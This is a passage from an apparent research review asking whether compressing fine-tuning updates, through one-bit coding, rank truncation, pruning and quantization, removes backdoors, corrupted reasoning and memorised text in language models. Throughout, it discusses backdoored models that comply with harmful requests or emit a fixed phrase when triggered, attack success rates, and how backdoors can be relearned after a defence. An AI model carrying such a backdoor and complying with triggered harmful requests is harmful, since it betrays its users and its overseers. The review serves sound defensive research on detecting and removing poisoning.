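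The model learned to answer directly, which is a useful behaviour, from the same update as the backdoor. But answering directly is a poor substitute for a skill the base model lacked, such as solving difficult maths problems, and a small share of the update may be enough to produce direct answers. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with the precision of the update. After Llama-2-7b had trained on TriviaQA for three epochs, one-bit coding raised its score from 55.7% to 61.3%, a retention of 1.75.

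The other two models don't settle the question because fine-tuning gave them no useful gain. Qwen's accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.3% with the backdoor data, and the one-bit version scored 63.8%. Mistral's fell from 54.1% to 50.3%. With a gain of 0.4 points or a decline, the share of the gain that survives compression is not a meaningful measure of retained skill. The model that kept its backdoor is one of these two, so it has no benign gain to compare with the backdoor.

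### More than one bit

Liu and colleagues also varied the rate from 1 to 8 bits on Llama-2-13b. TriviaQA accuracy recovered as the rate rose. They report that 2 or 3 bits brought it close to the uncompressed model's, while attack success increased only slightly.

This is some of the study's best evidence for preferential loss, because it suggests a range of rates at which most of the useful change has returned and most of the harm has not. However, shrinkage alone could also produce this pattern. For an update with Gaussian entries, a second bit raises the shrink factor from 0.64 to 0.81. If the change in answers needed 70% of the update and the harmful behaviours needed 90%, the second bit would restore only the change in answers.

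Liu and colleagues report that the one-bit version of Llama-2-13b sometimes produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, which broke the calculation of the next word and lowered the model's accuracy. Some of the recovery at higher rates may therefore come from this fault disappearing. The fault could also have lowered attack success, because a model with broken output does not give useful harmful answers. This makes the retention of 0.36 on Llama-2-13b less reliable than the 0.68 on the smaller model.

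### Behaviours that appeared without the trigger

Several of these backdoors were not narrow, so they cannot be used to test whether compression removes rare behaviours first. Qwen complied with 84% of harmful requests without the trigger and 76% with it, even though its training data included 100 safe answers to untriggered requests. In Qwen, one-bit coding removed a general weakening of refusals. Only the two Llama models learned to distinguish clearly between triggered and untriggered requests, with compliance gaps of 38 and 60 percentage points.

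The fixed sentence appeared even more often without the trigger. After three epochs, Llama-2-7b opened 54% of untriggered answers with it, and Mistral 60%. After one epoch, Llama-2-13b used it equally often with and without the trigger. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates to the task being easy, since the model only has to copy a pattern.

This leakage lets us compare the broad and narrow forms of one behaviour in the same update, a comparison they did not make. If we assume that the base model never uses the sentence, retention after three epochs was as follows.

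| Model | Fixed sentence without the trigger | Fixed sentence with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The broad form survived better in all three models, as the first view predicts. The difference was only a few answers out of 100 on the Llama models, but it was large on Mistral, where the compressed model used the sentence more often without the trigger (54%) than with it (34%). Coding had damaged the response to the trigger more than the general tendency to use the sentence, so testing only triggered prompts would have overestimated how much of the behaviour was gone.

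In Mistral's harmful backdoor, by contrast, the triggered behaviour survived coding better than the untriggered behaviour. Measured against the base's 37% on ordinary harmful requests, retention was about 0.93 with the trigger and 0.44 without it. Both figures are approximate because the base result used the stricter cut-off, but the triggered rate barely changed. Together, the two backdoors provide no consistent evidence that coding removes narrow behaviours first.

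### The model underneath

Coding moved each of these models back towards a chat model that had already been through safety training. For the Llama models, that chat model refused every test request. Refusals would come back even if coding merely weakened the whole update. The outcome could be quite different for a company that stores updates relative to a raw pretrained model, because the update would then also contain its chat and safety training.

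Mistral's base was far less safe, but this does not fully explain why its backdoor survived. Attack success fell only from 66% to 64% after coding, whereas it would have fallen to about 37% if coding had returned the model to its base. Liu and colleagues note that Mistral relies on a system prompt for its safety and is easily disturbed by fine-tuning, so a small share of the update might be enough to keep it from refusing. But Mistral also kept 41% of the triggered use of the fixed sentence, compared with 9% on Llama-2-7b. That behaviour doesn't involve refusals, so something else about Mistral's updates seems to have made them more robust. Mistral was also trained with a quarter of Llama's learning rate, although Qwen had the same low rate and lost its backdoor.

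The test sets are small, but sampling error cannot explain the main result on Llama. The compressed model had no successes in 100 attempts, so its true rate is probably below 4%, far from the uncompressed model's 47%. The smaller difference on Mistral is less certain, because the rates of 66% and 64% each have a margin of error of about nine points. The coding could have modestly raised or lowered Mistral's rate.

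Results can also vary because two fine-tunes on the same data can turn out differently. Liu and colleagues give one figure for each setting and do not report the spread between runs. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a later paper on harmful fine-tuning, reports three runs for each combination of six models and five amounts of harmful data, from 5 to 100 examples. It studies how to repair safety damage rather than how to compress updates.

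### What scaling alone might do

The study's largest gap is that it has no control in which the uncompressed update is multiplied by a constant below 1. Without this control, we cannot tell whether the one-bit code preferentially removed the backdoor or just weakened the whole update until the backdoor stopped working.

Scaling down an adapter can remove a backdoor. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) planted a backdoor in an adapter for Spark-X2.6-4B so that the model output a malicious command. They then scaled down the whole adapter and changed nothing else.

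| Share of the adapter kept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0% |

The backdoor lost most of its strength between scaling factors of 0.7 and 0.5, a range that includes the Gaussian shrink factor of 0.64. Shrinkage alone could therefore make one backdoor fail and leave another working, much as coding did on Llama and Mistral. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on 12 test prompts and an adapter for a different model. That adapter was also unusual because its backdoor was spread across all eight of its directions and survived the removal of the strongest one. David and colleagues compared coding with plain scaling, but on adapters that had learned faulty maths reasoning, not backdoors.

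### The explanation from intermediate layers

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into the words the model would predict if processing stopped there. They applied it to layers 16 to 23 of Llama-2-7b while the model read harmful requests, and recorded the five most common predictions at each layer.

In the original chat model, words associated with refusal, such as "Sorry" and "No", became more frequent in the deeper layers. They were scarcer in the fine-tuned model, but after one-bit coding the pattern again resembled the original's. The same happened with triggered requests in the backdoored model. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning breaks a link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, and that compression preserves the link by reducing the information the model absorbed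 in fine-tuning.

The observation is consistent with this account but does little to support it over others. A model that is about to refuse usually predicts refusal words some layers before the end. The one-bit model refused almost every request, so its later layers would probably resemble the original model's whatever caused the refusals. Removing the update's rarest components would produce this resemblance, and so would scaling the whole update down evenly.

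A more informative test would compare the internal states of the one-bit model with those of a model whose uncompressed update had been scaled by the same shrink factor. If they differed, that would show that coding does more than shrink the update. Mistral would be another useful case because its backdoor survived. If coding preserves the link to refusal, that link should still be broken in Mistral.

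### Does a zero attack rate mean the backdoor is gone?

Even a rate of 0% on Llama does not necessarily mean that one-bit coding removed all trace of the backdoor, because an update can make a harmful answer more likely without making it likely enough to appear. Fu and Gao looked for such traces by retraining models on five poisoned examples after a defence had reduced attack success to zero.

On the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an untouched base model had a 0% attack rate after one pass through the five examples and 100% after two. A model with a backdoored adapter reached 100% after one pass, even though the direction most closely tied to the trigger had been removed. When the adapter's directions were scrambled and its size was kept the same, the model relearned the backdoor no faster than the base. The faster relearning therefore came from what remained of the backdoor, not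 from the size of the update.

The removal had left about 58% of the adapter's response to the trigger. The head start disappeared only when removing more directions cut this to about 12%. If full updates behave the same way, one-bit coding would leave more than enough of the response for a backdoor to return quickly. Liu and colleagues did not retrain their compressed models, so this possibility remains open.

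The same results include adapters with one of the two thin matrices quantized to 8, 4 or 2 bits, all with an attack rate of 0% before retraining. Fu and Gao had probably quantized an adapter they had already treated, so this is probably not evidence that even mild compression of an adapter removes a backdoor. Rounding to 8 bits changes a matrix very little, and the quantized adapters relearned the backdoor with a training loss as low as 0.41, close to the treated adapter's 0.40.

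Other researchers choose which parts of an update to keep. *Safe Delta*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), estimates how much the changes in an update reduce safety, which BitDelta does not do. It keeps the changes that offer the most usefulness within a limit on the loss of safety, and adds a correction for the remaining damage. They report that the method preserved safety on four datasets without reducing the gains from benign fine-tuning.

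Huo and colleagues trained adapters that come close to what a fairer test needs. They used grade-school maths data with 5% poisoned examples, so each adapter learned both a useful skill and a backdoor. On Llama-3-8B, these models solved 72% of the maths problems on average and complied with 77% of triggered harmful requests. Coding such adapters at one bit, and scaling them down as a control, would allow a direct comparison of how well the maths skill and the backdoor survive, provided that the base model solves far fewer of the problems.

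## Does compression select against damage or only shrink the update?

David and colleagues compared one-bit coding with plain scaling on adapters that had learned to reason badly. The backdoor experiments lacked this control. Compression repaired some of the adapters so well that the model did better than before fine-tuning. Most of the repair, but not all, seems to come from shrinking the update.

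### Right answers with the wrong working

The training data came from MetaMathQA, which gives each maths question a worked solution and a final answer. David and colleagues moved each worked solution to a different question and left the final answers in place. A question about the price of apples might come with a correct calculation of a train's speed, then the correct price of the apples. They trained rank-16 adapters on 32,000 such examples in a single pass.

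These examples teach the model to write working unrelated to the question. They probably also teach something useful, since the final answers are right and each solution is a good example of step-by-step arithmetic. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models often reasoned better after training on model-written solutions that all ended in wrong answers, partly because many individual steps were correct.

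Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.6% of the GSM8K problems, and the corrupted adapter reduced this to 23.7%. David and colleagues then dropped half of the adapter's rank directions and stored the rest at one bit per value, an average of 0.52 bits per original value. With this compressed adapter, the model solved 82.9%, almost as many as with a clean adapter trained on matching solutions (83.2%). The same compression method also repaired corrupted adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B.

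They tested other sizes of Qwen2.5 with a more extreme code, which keeps only the strongest singular direction of each matrix and stores it at one bit. The scores below are for 500 of the GSM8K problems, so the last row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Model size | Base | Corrupted | Corrupted, then compressed | Clean | Share of the clean gain reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.0% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 45.2% | 0.09 |
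| 1.5B | 51.6% | 13.6% | 59.0% | 67.6% | 0.46 |
| 3B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 0.78 |
| 7B | 75.6% | 22.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 0.96 |

The compressed model beat the base at every size, although its two-point lead at 0.5B could be chance. Larger models came much closer to the clean result. They may have needed little more than the format of a worked solution, which the corrupted data still provided, whereas the smallest model had to learn how to solve the problems.

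For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, David and colleagues trained adapters to tag financial reports but paired each training item with another item's response. These corrupted adapters scored 53.0% and 51.8%, more than the base models' 24.6% and 32.4%, because even a wrong tag teaches the model which tags exist. Compressing the adapters raised the scores to 73.8% and 74.4%.

### How shrinking alone could beat the base

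A compressed model that outperforms both the base and the full fine-tune looks as if it has kept the good part of the update and lost the bad part. But scaling the whole update evenly can have the same effect. David and colleagues approximate performance U at a scale α, where 0 is the base and 1 the full update, with a curve that can be written as

U(α) ≈ U(0) + aα − bα²

The first term after U(0) is the gain from moving in the update's direction, and the second is the loss from moving too far. Performance peaks at α = a/(2b), and the updated model outperforms the base model at every scale between 0 and a/b.

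With a = 46 and b = 100, the full update lowers the score by 54 points and the best scale, 0.23, raises it by 5.3, matching the loss and gain on Qwen2.5-7B. The code behind the 82.9% result should leave about 0.2 of the update's strength, because it keeps half of the directions and one-bit coding shrinks an adapter with Gaussian entries to about 0.41 of its strength. A scale of 0.2 is close to the best one, so shrinkage could in principle explain the whole result. However, the curve is only a rough guide. One-bit coding of all 16 directions should give a scale of 0.41, where the curve predicts a score of about 80%, but the model scored 65%.

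### What the controls rule out

The table shows how the corrupted Qwen2.5-7B adapters scored after David and colleagues changed them in other ways. Each score is an average over three training runs. GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K problems with altered names and numbers.

| What remains of the update | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 77.6% | 71.4% |
| Everything, 16 bits | 23.8% | 15.5% |
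| Strongest direction, 1 bit | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| Strongest direction, 16 bits | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| All directions, 1 bit | 65.1% | 55.0% |
| All but the strongest direction, 16 bits | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| Random rank-1 projection, 16 bits | 80.1% | 72.1% |
| Everything, scaled to the size of the strongest direction | 23.9% | 13.8% |

Neither truncation nor coarse coding alone restored the model to the base model's score. Keeping only the strongest direction left it 35 points below the base, and coding every direction at one bit left it 12 points below. The damage also extended beyond the strongest direction, since the model still scored only 30.9% with that direction removed.

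The last row shows that truncation did not help merely by making the update smaller, since scaling down the whole update to the same size achieved nothing. Much stronger scaling might still have an effect, and this control may not have tested it, because the strongest direction can account for most of an update's size. If that direction held 80% of the total squared size, matching it would mean scaling the update by 0.89, far from the 0.2 to 0.4 that the one-bit codes should give.

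The random projection kept one random direction at full precision, so a good score requires neither coarse coding nor the strongest direction. It probably worked by removing nearly all of the update. A random direction among the adapter's 16 would hold a sixteenth of the update's squared size on average, and the GSM-Symbolic score was within a point of the base model's. With the strongest direction kept at one bit, the model scored six points above the base on the same test, so that update must have kept something useful.

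In the most informative control, David and colleagues kept the strongest direction at full precision and multiplied it by a constant below 1. With a suitable constant, the model recovered most of the accuracy that one-bit coding had given it, so the difference between 42.8% and 83.2% is mostly due to the direction's strength. When they gave the coded and uncoded versions the same size, the coded one kept a small advantage, possibly because one-bit coding makes all the entries in a row equally large, which weakens the biggest ones most.

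Storing the update more accurately could bring the damage back. In a further test on one adapter, David and colleagues varied the number of directions and the number of bits per value. When directions multiplied by bits came to 16 or less, many directions at one bit always did better than fewer directions at higher precision. The strongest direction alone scored 81.4% at one bit and 39.6% at 16 bits.

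### The same code on clean adapters

If compression selects against damage, it should help corrupted adapters much more than it hurts clean ones. David and colleagues compressed both kinds of adapter to about one bit per value, keeping all the directions.

| Model | Clean, uncompressed | Clean, one bit | Corrupted, uncompressed | Corrupted, one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2% | 82.4% | 23.7% | 65.8% |
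| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.2% | 65.7% | 19.8% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.9% | 59.3% | 15.7% | 24.2% |

The Qwen results fit this prediction very well. Relative to the base model, the clean adapter kept 0.86 of its gain, while the corrupted adapter kept only 0.22 of its damage. On Mistral, however, the clean adapter lost slightly more from compression than the corrupted one recovered. At 1.5 bits, the corrupted Mistral and Llama adapters did slightly worse than without compression, so any repair required a very low bit rate.

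Even the contrast on Qwen does not establish that compression selects against damage. Clean training tends to stop near the scale at which the model performs best, so a little shrinkage barely hurts performance. The corrupted update goes far past its best scale, so the same shrinkage improves performance a lot. The two retention figures also come from different adapters, so comparing them cannot show that compression removes damage preferentially.

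### Results outside the training task

David and colleagues also ran 72 tests on Qwen2.5-7B's base model, a clean fine-tune and the compressed corrupted version. On harder maths, the clean fine-tune kept 44% of the base model's accuracy, while the compressed corrupted version kept 97%. They interpret this as better generalisation.

Much of the difference probably comes from the format of the answers. The clean version scored 1.1% on multiple-choice high-school maths, too far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options to be explained by weak maths. The multiple-choice tests allow 32 tokens for a letter, and a model trained to write out solutions would often reach that limit before giving its answer. On MATH-500, which leaves room for working, the clean version scored 49.5%, the base 58.5% and the compressed corrupted version 59.0%. The clean fine-tune did lose some ability there,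 but far less than one would infer from the 44%.

A clean adapter with a matched norm still did worse on these tests, so the size of the update does not fully explain the result. On subjects far from maths, the compressed corrupted version stayed close to the base model, as expected if little of the update remained.

### Which directions did the damage

To locate the damage, David and colleagues split each corrupted adapter into its 16 singular directions and tested every consecutive run of directions, such as the first to the fourth, at full precision. For each direction, they then compared the runs that included it with those that did not. In the Qwen2.5 models, the strongest directions did the most harm, the middle ones helped, and the weakest made little difference.

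The order was the same in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The base model scored 25.0%, runs with the strongest direction averaged 24.0%, and runs that began between directions 2 and 9 averaged 28.7% to 31.8%. But the test had only 128 questions, so one percentage point is about one question.

Rank truncation keeps the strongest directions, so here it kept much of the damage and removed useful directions of middling strength. That explains why truncation alone repaired so little. It is also the opposite of the idea that harm lies in the weakest directions, which compression removes first. Truncation gives the smallest possible weight error for its rank, so this is another case in which low weight error is a poor guide to behaviour.

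However, the test does not separate a direction's content from its strength. Suppose that every direction has the same content, and that a direction of strength s adds s to performance and subtracts 0.15s². A direction of strength 10 then lowers performance by 5, one of strength 3 raises it by 1.65, and one of strength 0.3 raises it by only 0.29. This reproduces the pattern of harmful, useful and negligible directions with no difference in content.

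The rescaling experiment suggests that strength matters a great deal. The strongest direction badly damaged the model at full strength but lifted it above the base at one bit, so it must also carry much of the useful change. Testing the directions at equal strength would show whether the middle ones contain something better.

Another control gives some evidence that compression changes the content of the update and not only its size. David and colleagues trained corrupted adapters at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 16, then compressed all of them to one direction at one bit. The rank-1 adapter recovered to about 60%, and the others to between 78% and 81%. At higher ranks, training may have put some of the damage in directions that truncation could remove. But the rank-1 adapter might also have been stronger along its only direction and so needed more shrinking.

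### Strong directions in other adapters

Shuttleworth and colleagues also traced harm in adapters to strong directions. They decomposed the fine-tuned weight matrix rather than the update, and looked for strong singular directions unlike any in the base model. Adapters introduced many of these "intruder dimensions", while full fine-tuning introduced almost none. In one Llama 2-7B maths adapter, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 0.3 times its original strength. This removed a third of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning (measured as loss on pretraining text) and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%.

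When they instead weakened directions of similar strength that the base model already had, forgetting increased, so strength was not all that mattered. But this compares new directions with ones the base model relies on, not harmful parts of an update with useful ones.

*Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the strengths of an adapter's singular directions without retraining it. The method used 128 examples to estimate how sensitive the model was to each direction, then strengthened some directions and weakened others. The largest gain was on a commonsense test, where Llama-3.1-8B went from 74.0% to 78.4%. Overall shrinkage can't explain this gain, because the sum of the strengths was kept constant.

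Their evidence that particular directions are harmful is weaker than that gain suggests. Random changes to the strengths also improved scores in five of the eight combinations of model and task, mostly by less than a point. A direction that is useless for one task can be essential for another, and the method behind the largest gain also cut Qwen3-8B's score for following precise instructions from 59.0% to 17.3%.

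### Why full fine-tunes can look different

In full fine-tunes, the harmful part of an update does sometimes lie in its weakest directions. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on classification data with misleading cues. In one dataset, comments that mention certain identity groups are more often toxic, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Keeping only the strongest 5% to 20% of the update's directions reduced the accuracy gap caused by such cues by 23% to 68% and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. Keeping random directions or the weakest ones worked less well.

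Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from a partial return to the base model. They also tested a case where the only thing to learn was a misleading marker. As they truncated the update, the gap closed and accuracy rose from about 51% to 87%, the base model's level. The update contained no separate skill to preserve, so truncation only undid the fine-tuning.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) compare their method with plain scaling. They fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Their method keeps only the directions whose singular values are larger than random noise would produce. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value.

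| Method | Damage repaired on other benchmarks | Gains kept on other benchmarks | Accuracy kept on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weak directions | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Scaling the whole update | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |

Removing weak directions repaired about as much damage as scaling down the whole update, but kept more of the incidental gains. A larger scaling factor would presumably keep more of the gains but repair less of the damage. This comparison is better evidence that compression selects against damage than anything in the corrupted-adapter experiments. Abro and Tahir used no safety data, but the same truncation also restored safety behaviour that harmless fine-tuning had weakened.

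The type of training may explain part of the disagreement. Sun and Troitskii found that low-rank adapters kept nearly all of their reliance on misleading cues, whatever the rank. They suggest that full fine-tuning can leave weak patterns in the tail, while an adapter has to fit everything into a few directions.

How consistently the harm appears in the data probably matters too. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a component shared across training examples fills the strongest directions of the update if it is large enough relative to the rest. This happens because shared contributions add up while unrelated ones partly cancel. Over 32,000 examples, contributions of equal size add up to 32,000 times a single contribution if they all point in the same direction, but only about 179 times (the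 square root of 32,000) if their directions are random. The mismatch between question and working was in every corrupted example, so it should produce a stronger component than a cue that is right only some of the time.

These differences matter for codes that treat directions unequally. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) describes Delta-CoMe, which gives the most bits to an update's strongest directions and may drop the weakest. Delta-CoMe would preserve the most damaging part of a corrupted adapter, but it might remove some of the harm from the full fine-tunes with misleading cues. *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) questions Delta-CoMe's assumption that directions with larger singular values matter more.

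### Harmful but not narrow

The corruption affected every training example and had no trigger, so the damage appeared on maths questions in general. The experiments can therefore help to separate harmful changes from useful ones, but they do not test whether compression removes narrow behaviours before broad ones. The harm was also a loss of accuracy, measured on the same test as the benefit, so retention cannot be calculated separately for each. David and colleagues leave open whether naturally occurring training errors have the same structure.

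Varying the share of corrupted examples would make the experiment more relevant to rare behaviours. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) varies this share from 10% to 100%, and some versions pair wrong working with the correct answer. Compressing the updates from a series like this would show whether the damage is easier to remove when fewer training examples are corrupted. It would still not test backdoors, because the bad reasoning would have no trigger.

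There is some evidence about where backdoor behaviour sits. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to output a fixed word containing "HACK" in response to a trigger. They took the strongest direction of one matrix in a Llama-3.2-3B adapter and listed the 20 words it promoted most. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the first "HACK" word appeared on average at about position 5. At 3% it appeared at about position 10, and at 1% it was usually missing from the list.

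A backdoor can thus reach the strongest direction even when 95% of the training data is clean. Rank truncation would probably preserve such a backdoor, and might be more likely to remove one trained on 1% poisoned data. However, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not truncate the adapters. A backdoor could also work through an adapter's strongest direction without promoting a recognisable word.

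## Are backdoors lost in the way memorised facts are?

Few researchers have compressed updates that contain backdoors, but many have compressed whole models and checked what happened to rare or memorised material. Compression usually damages such material first. If models store backdoors in the same way, these results support the first view, that compression removes rarely used behaviours before broad skills.

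### Rare and difficult images

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied networks that sort photographs into classes. They removed between 30% and 90% of the weights during training, smallest first. Any two networks label some images differently, so the researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared the most common label for each image. If that label was "cradle" among the unpruned networks and "bassinet" among the pruned ones, they counted the image as affected by pruning. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct label.

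On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But the most common answer changed for 10.3% of the test images, and accuracy on 637 of the classes changed significantly more or less than average.

The affected images were difficult, but not necessarily rare. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) and to require a fine distinction between similar classes (44% against 9%).

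Rounding the weights to 8 bits affected far fewer classes, 119 or 144 depending on the method. Even those numbers overstate the effect, because with 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold for significance, about 50 would pass by chance. Storing the weights in 16 bits, which barely changes a network, produced 58. It also changed the most common answer for 2,019 images, compared with 5,136 after the heaviest pruning, so many of the disagreements are probably close calls that would differ between any two groups of 30 networks. Heavy pruning clearly hurt some classes more than others, but the evidence is much weaker for quantization, which has more in common with BitDelta.

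Medical images allow a more direct test of rarity, because some diseases are far less common than others. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used images of skin lesions and chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. For each class, they recorded how many weights they could remove before performance fell by 20%. Under all four pruning methods, that number was generally lower for rarer classes.

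One of the methods removed weights at random, so rare classes can suffer first even when pruning doesn't select weights by importance. Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks develop many overlapping features for common diseases but depend on only a few for rare ones. Two of the other methods pruned before fine-tuning, so their results partly show what a sparse network can learn rather than what pruning removes from a trained one.

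Difficult examples are also a mixed group. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes unusual images that a network could learn with more data from noise, such as a horse labelled as a donkey. Adding flipped and cropped copies to the training data helped networks with the unusual images much more than with the mislabelled ones. A poisoned example's response is wrong by the standards of the clean data, like a false label, but the trigger makes it predictable, so a model can learn it better from more examples, as with the unusual images.

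### Why memorised text looks unimportant on average

The most detailed evidence on language models is in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). Curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises as its weights move away from their trained values. A small change in a steep direction does more damage than a fairly large one in a flat direction.

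The loss on a single memorised passage rises very steeply when the weights move in certain directions, because the model has to get every word right. These directions differ from one passage to the next, so averaging the loss over many inputs reduces their curvature, but not the curvature of directions that all inputs use.

Suppose that 1,000 inputs all use one shared direction, which has a curvature of 1 for each of them. One input is a memorised passage that also has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999 inputs. Averaged over all the inputs, the curvature is 1 in the shared direction but only 0.1 in the passage's own direction, even though that direction matters most to the passage. The same averaging deprived the rare backdoor of bits in the water-filling example.

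A large model has far too many weights for anyone to compute its full curvature, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it from two small matrices for each weight matrix W. One, A, is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering W. The other, G, is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at W's output. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G pairs with each eigenvector vⱼ of A to form one rank-one direction, uᵢvⱼᵀ. Its curvature is approximately λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues, and the amount of W that lies along it is

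Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The edit ranks these directions by curvature and keeps those with the highest curvature, in order, until they account for a chosen share of the total. It sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest and reassembles the matrix. For example, if G and A both have eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the four directions have curvatures of 81, 9, 9 and 1. The first direction has 81% of the total, so keeping 60% means keeping only that direction.

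Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on about 20 million tokens of text and applied the edit to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They kept 60% of the curvature in two matrices per layer. Given the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage, the original model produced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model did so in 3.4%. On historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means the edited model was worse at predicting text.

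Other abilities held up much better than recitation, though not equally well.

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarest factual relations. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but changed by only a few points for the most common relations, such as a country's largest city. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

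The decline in mathematics is a problem for using such an edit as a defence. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's working exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or relied on precise mechanisms that few inputs use. In either case, its maths score fell by about a third, so the same edit might remove much of the maths from an update that taught both maths and a backdoor.

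Unlike ordinary quantization and BitDelta, this edit uses curvature to choose what to remove. The results are therefore better evidence about an ideal code, of the kind water-filling describes, than about the methods people use to compress updates.

Curvature may not be essential, though. When Merullo and colleagues instead removed weak singular directions, which requires no data, recitation fell to 3.0% with slightly less damage to perplexity. They suggest that the strongest singular directions tend to line up with the directions of highest curvature. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with 10% false labels. Both edits cut the rate at which the classifier repeated the false labels to 3.5%, but the curvature edit restored the true label for 66.5% of those images, compared with 58.9% for removing weak singular directions. For the language models, they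 chose the edits by testing various layers and strengths on memorised passages, so an untargeted compressor would probably do less well.

### Memorised text under ordinary compression

Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, tested standard rounding methods on passages that three Pythia models had memorised. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 32 exactly. The table shows how much of this recitation each model retained after rounding, next to a measure of general prediction (the original model's perplexity divided by the compressed model's).

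| Model size | Recitation, 8 bits | Prediction, 8 bits | Recitation, 4 bits | Prediction, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.389 | 0.708 |
| 410 million | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.273 | 0.579 |
| 1 billion | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.959 |

Recitation always fell further than general prediction, but the largest model still recited 72% of its passages at 4 bits. Sasi concludes that quantization is not a privacy defence and that larger models will keep even more. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is based on three models, and the middle-sized one kept the least.

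Exact recitation is also a strict test, because a single wrong token counts as failure. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 32 tokens right only 72% of the time (0.99³²). A 1% loss of accuracy per token could therefore explain the whole decline in the largest model. Perplexity has no such threshold, so comparing the two measures may exaggerate how selectively quantization removes memorised text.

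Pruning produces a similar pattern. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, removed the smallest weights from Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Afterwards, the smallest model recited about 18% as much as before and the largest about 64%, even though they pruned the largest roughly three times as heavily. Perplexity rose by 19% and 11% respectively. The figures for small models are unreliable, because the unpruned 410-million-parameter model recited about 1.5% of test passages in one set of results and 0.5% in another.

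Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, instead removed whole attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They chose heads that a model didn't need to predict Wikipedia text. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL reduced the number of passages it recited from 5,540 to 473 and slightly improved its predictions. They measured usefulness only on the benchmark they had used to choose the heads, so other abilities could have suffered more.

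Their measurements also show that high confidence did not protect memorised passages from pruning, which bears on whether training a behaviour to high confidence protects it. Before pruning, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's first choice of token in memorised passages led the second by an average of 8.79 logits, making it about 6,600 times as likely. In other text the lead was 2.01 logits, or about 7 times. Pruning cut the lead in memorised passages to 3.60 logits, or about 37 times, and hardly changed it elsewhere. The passages were lost because pruning removed much of the source of the model's confidence and a single wrong token counted as failure.

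### Facts that fail early and facts that reappear

Recalling a fact is less demanding than reciting a passage, since the wording can vary. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned models of 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% relative to the original. The limit was about 30% for trivia questions answered from memory. It was 50% to 60% when the prompt included a text containing the answer, and about 60% when the models had to learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt.

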